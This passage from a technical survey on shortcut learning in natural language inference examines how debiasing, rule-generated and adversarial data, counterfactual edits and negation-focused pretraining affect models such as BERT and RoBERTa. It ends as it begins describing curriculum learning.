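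To find out where the pretrained models had learned this, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models also fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples in the training data.

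Models need more examples to learn harder patterns. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, all of them soon reached 100%. They then tried PAWS, which tests whether two questions made of the same words have the same meaning. Its sentences average 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS, and have more complex structures. After almost 12,000 training examples, the models had only just reached about 90%.

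These results fit the uneven gains from debiasing. Debiasing has helped most on HANS, which tests the overlap shortcut, and MultiNLI contains hundreds of counterexamples to that shortcut that reweighting can emphasise. MultiNLI has only 77 examples of downward inference, which is probably a harder pattern than most of those in HANS.

### Words that the answer depends on

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the correct answer. If hypotheses ending in two exclamation marks happened to be mostly neutral, a model could ignore the marks and lose nothing. A model that treats "not" as proof of a contradiction also goes wrong, but it cannot ignore the word, because it needs it to find the right label.

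Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let *x* be a word in a sentence pair, *y* a label and *c* the rest of the pair. Let *Y(x)* be the label the pair would have with *x*, and *Y(x′)* the label it would have with another suitable word in place of *x*.

The **probability of necessity (PN)** is the chance that replacing the word changes the label:

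PN = P( Y(x′) ≠ y | the word is x, the label is y, the rest is c )

The **probability of sufficiency (PS)** is the chance that inserting the word produces the label:

PS = P( Y(x) = y | the word is not x, the label is not y, the rest is c )

The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, while replacing it with "never" keeps it. If four out of five suitable replacements change the label, PN is 0.8 for this pair.

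Replacing "also" with "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will also grow" produces a contradiction, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 for this pair. If the hypothesis is "The bank will also grow", the pair is neutral before and after the same change, so PS is 0. Averaged over many pairs, "not" has a high probability of necessity (PN) and a PS well below 1, so it is necessary in many cases but not sufficient.

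Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model fill in replacements and then labelling the new pairs themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly above 0. Hossain and colleagues' reading of MultiNLI suggests a similar value for negation, since deleting it would have changed the label of about 76% of the contradictions.

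A model that cannot detect "not" must fail on some pairs. It would give "The differential will grow" and "The differential will not grow" the same label, so it would get at most one right.

Joshi and colleagues tested this by erasing cues from a large RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. They repeatedly found and removed the direction in the model's internal state that best revealed the cue. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about word overlap was gone, and accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. When they erased information about negation, accuracy stayed stable for longer and then dropped suddenly. Erasing an artificial cue made of exclamation marks had little effect. Removing hundreds of directions may also destroy other useful information, so the size of the drop only roughly indicates how much the model depended on the cue.

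PoE and reweighting weaken a cue's link with the label rather than erasing the cue. This is safer, but it doesn't teach the model how the cue combines with the rest of the sentence. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high word overlap, with the three labels equally common so that overlap could not predict the label. The model did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments.

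This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. When overlap is high, a model may need to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week". When overlap is low, it may need to know that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing the labels removed the shortcut, but the model still had no examples of the knowledge the other group required.

A low score on HANS can also reflect both a shortcut and a missing skill. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with high overlap. BERT got 12.9% and 82.5% right. If overlap alone caused the errors, the two sets should be about equally hard. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires a model to understand passives and words such as "probably" in constructions that are rare in MultiNLI.

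Removing cues can also remove the information a model needs to learn the task. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with the XOR function, which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the output by itself, but together they determine it. If we balance the combinations too, by adding a copy of each one with the opposite output, the inputs no longer predict the output at all.

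In MoNLI, the test of reversed inferences, a pair is an entailment if either the noun becomes more general or "not" applies to it, but not both. If a bias model were strong enough to use this combination, debiasing would treat the skill itself as a shortcut and discourage the main model from learning it.

### Switching to another shortcut

Removing the link between single words and labels does not force a model to learn how words combine. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does. It might then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

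Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested whether debiasing leads to this kind of substitution. They built six tasks with two labels each. Three use pairs of ten-number sequences and ask one of these questions:

- Does the first sequence start with the larger number?
- Do the first five numbers of the first sequence have the larger sum?
- Is the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence divisible by 7, 11 or 13? (This is the factorisation task.)

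The other three tasks use English sentences. One tests synonyms and antonyms, another tests "and" and "or", and the third tests pronouns that take common sense to interpret. In the third task, for example, a model has to decide whether "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders" means that the sniper had orders.

The researchers added two artificial cues to each task, a token cue and an overlap cue. In the number tasks, the token cue is a "1" in one of the sequences for one label and a "2" for the other. For the overlap cue, the two sequences have the same last number for one label and the same second-to-last number for the other. The researchers debiased BERT against only the token cue, as if the overlap cue were unknown.

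They then tested BERT on pairs where the cues were unrelated to the correct label, and counted how often its answer matched the one a cue suggested. This rate is 50% if the cue has no influence and 100% if it decides every answer. The table shows the results for the overlap cue, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
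| Larger first number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Larger sum | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Factorisation | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| "And" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Common sense | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and PoE almost completely removed the influence of the token cue. With ordinary training, 85% to 99% of answers matched it, and after debiasing only 47% to 50% did. But the influence of the overlap cue rose on every task, and on factorisation it determined nearly every answer. A researcher who checked only the token cue would have missed this and considered both methods a success. Accuracy on pairs with neither cue barely changed, and the largest gain was 2.5 points, from PoE on synonyms and antonyms.

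The shift to the overlap cue was consistent only for reweighting and PoE, although Ravichander and colleagues describe it as consistent in general. Confidence regularisation reduced the influence of the overlap cue on three tasks and was less reliable at removing the token cue.

Part of the shift may come from a shortcut that BERT learned before debiasing. If an ordinary BERT has learned both cues but follows the token cue wherever it appears, it can use the overlap cue only on the remaining pairs. Without the token cue, it would use the overlap cue on more pairs. In either case, the debiased model relies on a cue that its developers have not tested.

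### Hard tasks without shortcuts

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether the models had failed only because a second shortcut was available. They rebuilt the six tasks with the token cue as the only shortcut and debiased BERT against it. The table shows BERT's accuracy on pairs without the cue, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
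|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| Larger sum | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Factorisation | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| "And" and "or" | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Common sense | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

BERT no longer had a usable shortcut, but it still scored close to 50% on factorisation and common sense with every debiasing method, so removing the shortcut did not lead it to the right approach.

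The researchers also measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs and uses a model that learns from the labels as they arrive. With two equally common labels, guessing takes one bit per pair. The factorisation labels took 16,426 bits, and the test set has 16,417 pairs. If the measure covers the whole test set, as these figures suggest, BERT had learned nothing that helped it predict the labels. The labels for comparing first numbers took only about 0.24 bits per pair, and those for comparing sums took 0.43.

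Debiasing most clearly improved the skill of comparing first numbers. Reweighting raised accuracy by almost 9 points, and PoE raised it by more than 8. BERT could already do much of the task, and both methods made it use that ability more consistently. This supports Ravichander and colleagues' view that debiasing can help when a model can learn a task but uses a shortcut instead.

But debiasing did not always help, even when BERT could learn the task. BERT could also compare sums, yet PoE lowered its accuracy on that task by 15 points. No method helped with synonyms and antonyms, and there was almost no room for improvement on "and" and "or". Even the gain on first numbers depended on the set-up. When the training data contained both cues, ordinary BERT scored 94.5% on this task and BERT with reweighting scored 94.0%.

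BERT's failures followed training on small datasets, with 5,000 pairs for the factorisation task and 2,080 for the common-sense task. A larger model or more data might do better. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that by 2022 models had reached 90% on WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar pronoun puzzles, but they warn that large models may solve such benchmarks partly through subtler shortcuts.

### What remains inside a debiased model

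The results so far concern a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked at its internal state instead. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's internal state whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. Other probes looked for word overlap. They measured how easily a probe could find the cue with

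compression = bits needed by guessing / bits needed with the probe

A value of 1 means that the probe is no help. Higher values mean that the information is easier to read.

Debiasing made negation words, the cue it targeted, easier for a probe to find. On SNLI, compression (higher means easier to find) was 2.01 before BERT had any NLI training, 3.48 after ordinary training, and as high as 5.24 after debiasing. When half the examples contained negation, the probe needed about 0.29 bits per example for the ordinary model and 0.19 for the debiased one. On MultiNLI, compression rose from 2.42 to as much as 2.85.

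The same happened with overlap on MultiNLI. One debiased model correctly classified 75.3% of the false hypotheses in HANS's lexical overlap group, compared with 38.9% for ordinary BERT. But the overlap cue also became easier to read, with compression rising from 3.2 to 4.8, and stronger debiasing made it even easier.

On SNLI, two debiased models were exceptions, doing better on HANS although overlap had become harder to read. Mendelson and Belinkov report that models with better results on challenge sets tended to have more readable cues, except for negation on MultiNLI. That pattern is uncertain because each correlation covers only six to eight models and none is strong enough to rule out chance. The finding that most debiased models had higher compression than ordinary BERT is better evidence.

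Joshi and colleagues explain the finding by arguing that some words are necessary to interpret a sentence. A model that interprets "not good" correctly has to combine "not" with "good", and a probe can detect "not" in the result. Negation should therefore remain easy to detect even when a model uses it better, whereas an irrelevant cue can become harder to detect once it stops predicting the label.

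One experiment used small networks and sequences of ten numbers. In the first task, the label depended on whether the first two numbers were the same, and the presence of a "2" was irrelevant. In the second, a "2" anywhere in the sequence reversed the label, much as "not" can reverse an inference. As the correlation between "2" and the label weakened, the presence of a "2" became harder to read from the network's internal state in the first task, but it stayed easy to read in the second, even when the correlation was gone.

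The MultiNLI results agree only in part. The table shows compression for a large RoBERTa. The researchers linked exclamation marks to the neutral label as an artificial cue, and the balanced data is a subset in which this cue does not predict the label.

| Training | Negation | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced data | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
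| PoE | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss, a form of reweighting | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The results of balancing the data fit the explanation well, since the exclamation marks became much harder to read while negation and overlap did not. But the marks stayed easy to read under PoE and debiased focal loss. The explanation also accounts better for a necessary cue staying readable than for it becoming more readable. Another possible cause is that a model trained with PoE learns to counteract the bias model, as Clark and colleagues found with artificial cues, and to do that it has to detect the cue.

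As Mendelson and Belinkov also point out, being able to detect a cue inside a model therefore doesn't mean that debiasing has failed. It doesn't show that the model understands negation either, because their probe detects only whether a negation word is present, not what the word applies to. They also probed for nine other properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, and found little difference between debiased and ordinary models. Debiasing changed how BERT stored the shortcuts much more than how it stored grammar.

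In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether debiasing gives a model better information for the task itself. One of their tests used MultiNLI, with negation words as the shortcut. Among the training examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, 11,158 were contradictions, 1,521 were entailments and 1,992 were neutral. They divided the data into six groups, by label and by whether negation was present, and measured BERT's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

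The last layer of the network turns its internal state into an answer. They then replaced this layer in the trained network with a new one, trained on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. If robust training had produced a better internal state, its advantage should have remained after this step.

The advantage of robust training methods over ordinary training mostly disappeared with a new last layer. For ordinary BERT, the new layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 67.5% to 72.6%. Across all six text and image datasets, no robust method then beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points, and the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the training method. The robust methods had mainly changed how much weight the last layer gave to information the network already had.

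The methods in this study use the group labels or class sizes directly instead of a bias model, so the result may not fully apply to PoE. Still, it fits what happened with first numbers and factorisation. Changing the weights does little unless the network already has the information the task requires.

### From artificial tasks to MultiNLI

The shift to a second shortcut is much smaller in real NLI data than in the artificial factorisation task. When Liu and colleagues debiased BERT against word overlap, its accuracy on pairs with misleading word patterns fell by 3 to 4 points. In the artificial task, the overlap cue went from determining some answers to determining almost all of them.

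One reason is that the artificial cues are unusually strong. With ordinary training, the token cue matched at least 85% of BERT's answers. By contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing a negation word from a MultiNLI hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by only 7.9 points. Real data also contain many weak cues instead of two strong ones, so a model that stops using one has no other single cue that works as well.

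In other ways, the artificial tasks are easier than real data. Every training pair in the number comparison task requires comparing numbers, and the labels contain no errors. In MultiNLI, few pairs depend on comparing numbers, and some labels are wrong or debatable. When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or PoE relied more on the hidden cue. The same methods would therefore likely produce a smaller gain on numbers in MultiNLI than on the number comparison task.

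The four explanations do not all apply equally well to other datasets and models. The shortage of downward inferences was found by counting real training pairs, and the need for negation words follows from what the sentences mean. The size of the shift to other shortcuts depends heavily on the dataset. The limits on what a model can learn depend on the model, and most of these experiments used BERT, which dates from 2018. Ravichander and colleagues found similar behaviour in the larger DeBERTa on the three English tasks, but they did not test models that answer from a prompt.

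The count of 77 downward inferences matters less for large language models, because they can learn about quantifiers and negation from other text before they see an NLI dataset. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues expected such models to be a promising way around the problem. The choice of NLI examples still matters when a developer fine-tunes these models. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* reports that favouring more complex training pairs improved results on difficult datasets from other sources.

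## Adding training examples and choosing their order

Reweighting existing training examples can't teach a skill that very few of them require, so researchers have also added new examples. A program can generate these from rules, or people can write them to fool a model or edit existing pairs just enough to change the label.

A model that scores better after training on added examples may have learned the skill, or only the form of those examples. The most useful check is to test whether it also improves on constructions that the added data do not contain.

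### Downward inferences made by rule

MultiNLI has too few downward inferences, so Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated about 36,000 pairs for *HELP* with a program that works in five steps.

1. It picks a sentence with an operator such as "no", "every" or "if" from a collection with annotated grammar and word senses. Take "No boys are dancing."
2. It works out the direction of each position. "No" makes the position of "boys" downward entailing.
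3. It puts in a broader or narrower word, or drops a modifier or a phrase joined by "and" or "or". Here "boys" becomes "schoolboys".
4. It derives the label. "No boys are dancing" entails "No schoolboys are dancing."
5. It swaps the two sentences to get a second pair, which is neutral.

The result includes 21,192 downward and 7,784 upward inferences. Of 500 pairs that the researchers read, 146 were unnatural. In one, the program had replaced "experience" with a more general word, producing the premise "You have no driving happening".

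In their paper on the MED test set, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without HELP. The table shows BERT's accuracy on MED in each case.

| MED pairs | Number of pairs | MultiNLI only | With HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downward | 3,270 | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| All upward | 1,820 | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| Doubly reversed (upward) | 240 | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Downward with "or" | 138 | 80.4% | 40.6% |
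| Upward with "or" | 96 | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward with "if" and similar words | 120 | 15.8% | 20.0% |

BERT's accuracy improved greatly on downward inferences and fell moderately on upward ones. It must have learned something about when the direction of entailment changes, because its upward accuracy would have collapsed if it had learned to treat every position as downward entailing.

Results on doubly reversed pairs suggest that BERT, after training on HELP, reversed the inference whenever a sentence contained a downward operator, even if a second one cancelled the first. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "every" and "not" cancel out. A model that ignores both words gets this right. DeBERTa's accuracy on double negation collapsed in the same way after training on MoNLI. HELP does contain some doubly reversed pairs, such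 as "If there's no water, there's no whisky", which entails "If there's no facility, there's no whisky", but apparently too few to teach the rule.

The drop on downward pairs with "or" probably has a related cause. "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails the shorter sentence "Not many campers have caught a cold." In most downward inferences the entailed sentence is longer, and BERT may have learned that pattern.

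Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on up to 5,000 pairs from HELP without MultiNLI. Training on one direction improved accuracy in that direction and reduced it in the other. When they mixed the two directions, BERT did better on whichever made up more than half of the training pairs. They suggest that MultiNLI, which is more than ten times the size of HELP, keeps upward accuracy from falling further.

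Much of the downward gain carried over to new material. Most MED pairs are crowdsourced and come from the same collection of sentences as HELP, but 1,314 come from linguistics publications and older test sets. On these 1,314 pairs, downward accuracy rose from 33.8% to 69.5%, almost the same level as on the crowdsourced pairs. However, upward accuracy fell by 13.7 points, compared with 3.5 on the crowdsourced pairs.

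It is less clear how well BERT coped with new words. Yanaka and colleagues report that the vocabularies of HELP and MED overlap by 15.2%. If this is a share of HELP's 15,000 words, the overlap is about 2,300 words, more than half of MED's 4,023. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* uses a stricter method, splitting HELP so that the sentence around the changed word never appears in both the training and the test data.

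Adding relevant pairs worked better than adding a larger number of less relevant ones. On a small set of logical inferences from the GLUE benchmark, BERT's score rose from 17.8 to 51.2 with HELP, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It rose only to 26.3 with 500,000 of Geiger and colleagues' multiply-quantified sentence pairs, which do not involve broader and narrower words. The larger set also lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 6 points, while HELP lowered it by less than half a point.

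Yanaka and colleagues found 68 test problems that every model got wrong, whether or not HELP was added to its training data. In one, the models inferred "He is in London" from "He is either in London or in Paris." HELP contains about 21,000 problems of the hardest types, so the researchers doubt that a lack of data caused these errors. Their argument is stronger for added modifiers than for "or", because HELP has only 438 pairs for "or".

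### From one phrase to other constructions

The narrowest gain came from training for the negation stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. Naik and colleagues added the phrase to a copy of every MultiNLI training pair and retrained two networks on the copies and originals together. One of them, a simple recurrent network, improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the test, close to the 70.1% it scored on unchanged pairs. But it scored 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red" instead, because it had learned to disregard only the phrase it was trained on.

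The second network did worse. Its score on the negation test rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) got much broader gains from far fewer examples. They asked why BERT treats "The lawyer saw the actor" as entailing "The actor saw the lawyer". BERT might not represent the necessary grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or it might represent the grammar but not use it for inference, in which case a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

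Their best method used a MultiNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. Swapping its subject and object gave the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair was labeled neutral. Some of these labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer.

The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI. With the largest set, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs for which the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The results come from 15 training runs for each size, which matters because single runs of BERT vary widely on these pairs.

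With 405 or more added pairs, BERT got every HANS pair with swapped subject and object right. It also improved on constructions that the added data did not target:

- On relative clauses, accuracy rose from 33% to 83%. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists."
- On prepositional phrases, it rose from 41% to 89%. From "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it does not follow that the doctors saw the manager.
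- On pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", it rose from 2% to 50%.

Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label brought no improvement, so discouraging BERT from relying on shared words was not enough.

Passives were an exception. Even with the largest set of swapped pairs, BERT rejected only 13% of false inferences like the one from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor". Adding passive sentences to the training data was even less effective, with a score of 1%. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT had not learned enough about passives in pretraining. It may also have learned to notice changes in the order of nouns and verbs, which would not help with the passive pairs because that order stays the same.

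The swapped pairs also made BERT reject more true hypotheses that consist of words from the premise. Debiasing has a similar side effect, but debiased models were no better at telling true from false hypotheses when the words were rearranged. With the swapped pairs, BERT got better at rejecting false hypotheses even in grammatical constructions that the pairs did not contain, which is good evidence that it made more use of grammar it had already learned.

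### Examples written to fool a model

Rules can produce only problems their designers have thought of. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, instead paid people to find a model's weaknesses. They built their dataset, ANLI, in three rounds of the following procedure.

1. A worker gets a short passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis that should have that label.
2. The current model labels the pair. If it is right, the worker sees its probabilities and tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the others.
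3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the pair, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and existing datasets, and the next round begins.

This process produced 162,865 training pairs. Workers fooled the first model, a large BERT, with 18% of their hypotheses, counting only those the checkers confirmed. The rate fell to 8% or 9% for the RoBERTa models in the next two rounds.

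The table shows RoBERTa's results on the stress tests with and without ANLI in its training data, which also included SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset. For tests with two parts, the figures are for the first part.

| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

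Nie and colleagues describe ANLI as particularly useful for all four tests, but the table supports this only for numbers and antonyms. The gain on numbers fits the dataset's contents. An expert classified 500 development examples from each round and found that 38% in the first round and 32% in the second involved numbers or quantities, most often dates and ages.

ANLI's passages look nothing like the algebra sentences in the number test, so RoBERTa did not improve by learning the test's format. But it may not have learned to compare numbers either, since a model can score much higher just by no longer following the test's misleading cues.

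The flat score on negation is also hard to interpret. The test measures whether an irrelevant phrase distracts a model, and ANLI's workers had no reason to add such phrases to their examples. Training on ANLI could have improved RoBERTa's understanding of "not" without affecting this score.

Training on one round of ANLI helped little on the next. On the third round's test set, BERT scored 28.8% after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, 33.4% with the first two rounds of ANLI added, and 46.1% with the third round as well. Guessing would give 33%. The third round also introduced new kinds of text, such as news and fiction, which may partly explain why the earlier rounds helped so little.

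Asking workers to write examples that fool a model did not remove the workers' habits from the data. A RoBERTa model trained and tested on hypotheses alone scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, slightly below the 48.9% and 44.4% it scored when it was also given the premises. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to test sets so hard that the premise helped RoBERTa very little. Whatever the reason, a score in the forties on these rounds is weak evidence that a model reasons about the premise.

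### Small edits that change the label

In counterfactual augmentation, a person changes the premise or hypothesis of an existing pair as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. For example, a premise in which a lady stands beside her two children while they eat a pizza entails "The two children near the lady are eating something". Replacing "eating" with "drinking" gives a contradiction. The two hypotheses are otherwise identical, so only the changed word can explain the different labels.

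The best-known dataset of this kind for NLI is by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. According to *PairCFR* (2024), it has 2,266 pairs from SNLI and four edited versions of each, 9,064 in total. For each of the two other labels, workers made one version by editing the premise and another by editing the hypothesis. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, which makes cues in the hypothesis less useful for predicting the label.

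In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether adding counterfactually edited examples produces better models. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus 6,600 edited ones, and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training with the edited pairs gave better results on MultiNLI than the originals alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. On the negation stress test, it gave worse results than either of the other sets.

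This is partly because small edits add little variety. The edited dataset contains about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a more specific explanation. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and suppose that some genuine clue, such as the number of children, has the average value *yμ*. If an edit changes the label to −*y* by changing a different word, the clue keeps its old value. The average product of clue and label is then

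½ · (y · yμ) + ½ · (−y · yμ) = ½μ − ½μ = 0

When an edit changes the label but leaves a clue unchanged, that clue appears unrelated to the label, so a linear model gives it no weight. A model trained on the change from "eating" to "drinking" could learn to compare only verbs and then miss a change from "two" to "three". In a simple case with equally strong genuine and misleading clues, Joshi and He prove that editing can make a model worse than leaving the data unedited. This happens when the edited clues carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by the squares of their average values.

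They found the same problem in RoBERTa by training it on one type of edit and testing it on others. Each training set had 1,400 pairs. The last two columns show accuracy on edits that changed a negation or a number word. None of the three edited training sets included these kinds of edits.

| Training data | Same type of edit | Negation | Number words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | – | 69.3% | 74.4% |
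| Single words replaced | 79.7% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Words inserted | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Phrases replaced | 75.3% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on any of the three kinds of edited data gave lower scores on negation and numbers than training on ordinary pairs did. Inserting words lowered scores the most, by 14 points on negation and 8 on number words. The other four differences are between 2.5 and 4.5 points, and three of them are only about as large as the typical variation between training runs. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

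The edits were meant to remove misleading cues, but they also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Workers often changed a label by inserting "not", so hypotheses with negation were contradictions even more often than in the original pairs. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but is not a contradiction, RoBERTa scored 55.7% when trained with edited data and 63.3% when trained with ordinary data.

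### Extra training on negation

Three other methods target negation specifically.

**BERTNOT**, from Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trains BERT before it learns NLI. A program takes a Wikipedia sentence, such as "Humans have a rational soul", negates it, and removes a word: "Humans do not have a rational ___." BERT receives both sentences, and the loss penalises it for filling the gap with "soul":

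L = −log(1 − p(soul))

The loss is 2.3 if BERT gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. Other training examples repeat the sentence without the negation, and BERT has to keep its original predictions for those. On a separate set of negated facts, such as "iOS is not developed by ___", BERT's first choice was the excluded answer about 9% of the time before this training and about 4% after. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, point out that a model could do well on this test by answering at random whenever a sentence contains a negation.

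**Affirmative interpretations** are sentences that express the meaning of a negated sentence without negation. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (Hossain and Blanco, 2022) collected them from 14.6 million English sentences with Norwegian or Spanish translations. Hossain and Blanco looked for translations where only one of the two languages used a negation, and translated the foreign sentence back into English. This produced 153,273 pairs, such as "I have no doubt that we will reach our goal" and "We shall surely get there!" In a sample of 100 pairs, 78 were correct. Since the two sentences in a pair should mean the same, each entails the other, which gives 306,546 new entailed pairs for training RoBERTa.

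**Polarity prediction** is Rezaei and Blanco's method. In one version, a model receives a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the other, which worked better overall, it receives two sentences and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text. A program makes false continuations by adding or removing a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" was followed by "It didn't display any images," and the false continuation is "It displayed some images." Both versions use ordinary text and need no human labels.

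All three studies tested their models on the pairs that Hossain and colleagues made in 2020 by adding "not" to the main verb. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training. For polarity prediction, it gives the second version.

| Method and model | RTE pairs | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| BERTNOT, BERT-base | 65.5% → 74.5% | 44.2% → 46.0% | 60.6% → 60.9% |
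| Affirmative interpretations, RoBERTa | 62.5% → 78.1% | 51.9% → 54.9% | 66.7% → 67.9% |
| Polarity prediction, BERT-base | 52.7% → 74.5% | 44.8% → 47.4% | 63.5% → 65.0% |
| Polarity prediction, RoBERTa-large | 84.7% → 87.2% | 56.0% → 56.5% | 69.9% → 69.9% |

The large gains on the RTE pairs are less impressive than they look. Except for RoBERTa-large, which started with a high score, every model in the table still scores below what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Choosing that label more often could produce much of the gain. Starting scores also vary between studies. Ordinary BERT scored 65.5% in one and 52.7% in another, a bigger difference than the whole gain from BERTNOT.

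No method gained more than 1.5 points on the MultiNLI pairs, where giving the same answer every time scores poorly. These pairs negate the main verb, as do the programs that generate the training examples for BERTNOT and polarity prediction. The pairs therefore test whether the extra training carries over to a new task, but reveal little about whether it helps with new forms of negation.

CondaQA is a better test of whether the training helps with other forms of negation. It asks questions about passages with more than 200 different negating expressions, such as "a lack of" and "instead of", while the rules of Rezaei and Blanco cover only "not", "n't" and "never". The second version of polarity prediction raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on CondaQA from 64.9% to 68.0%. The share of questions it answered correctly for both the original passage and all three edited versions rose from 29.6% to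 34.0%. The smaller RoBERTa-base gained more accuracy, going from 48.2% to 57.3%.

Not all of this gain comes from better handling of negation. RoBERTa-base gained 15.5 points on passages with the negation edited out, twice its gain on the original passages. RoBERTa-large gives more convincing evidence of better negation handling, with a gain of 4.5 points on the original passages and 1.5 on the edited ones. But both models also trained on CondaQA's own examples before the test, so the extra training may have helped them learn from those examples rather than taught them about "a lack of" directly.

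Rezaei and Blanco tested only BERT and RoBERTa, with at most 355 million parameters. They acknowledge that larger models may already handle negation better, and recommend the method mainly for small models that need little compute.

### Choosing the order

Curriculum learning changes the order in which a model trains on its examples, usually from easy to hard. It has three parts.

- A **difficulty score** ranks the examples. It can be simple, such as sentence length or the number of negations, or it can be the loss of another model on each example.
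- A **pacing schedule** determines how much of the ranked data the model may use at each point. Let *t* be the amount of training so far, measured in passes through the data, *c₀* the share available at the start, and *T* the point at which everything becomes available. A simple schedule is c(t) = min(1, c₀ + (1 − c₀) · t / T).
- A **stopping rule** ends the training, for instance when the score on held-out examples has stopped improving.

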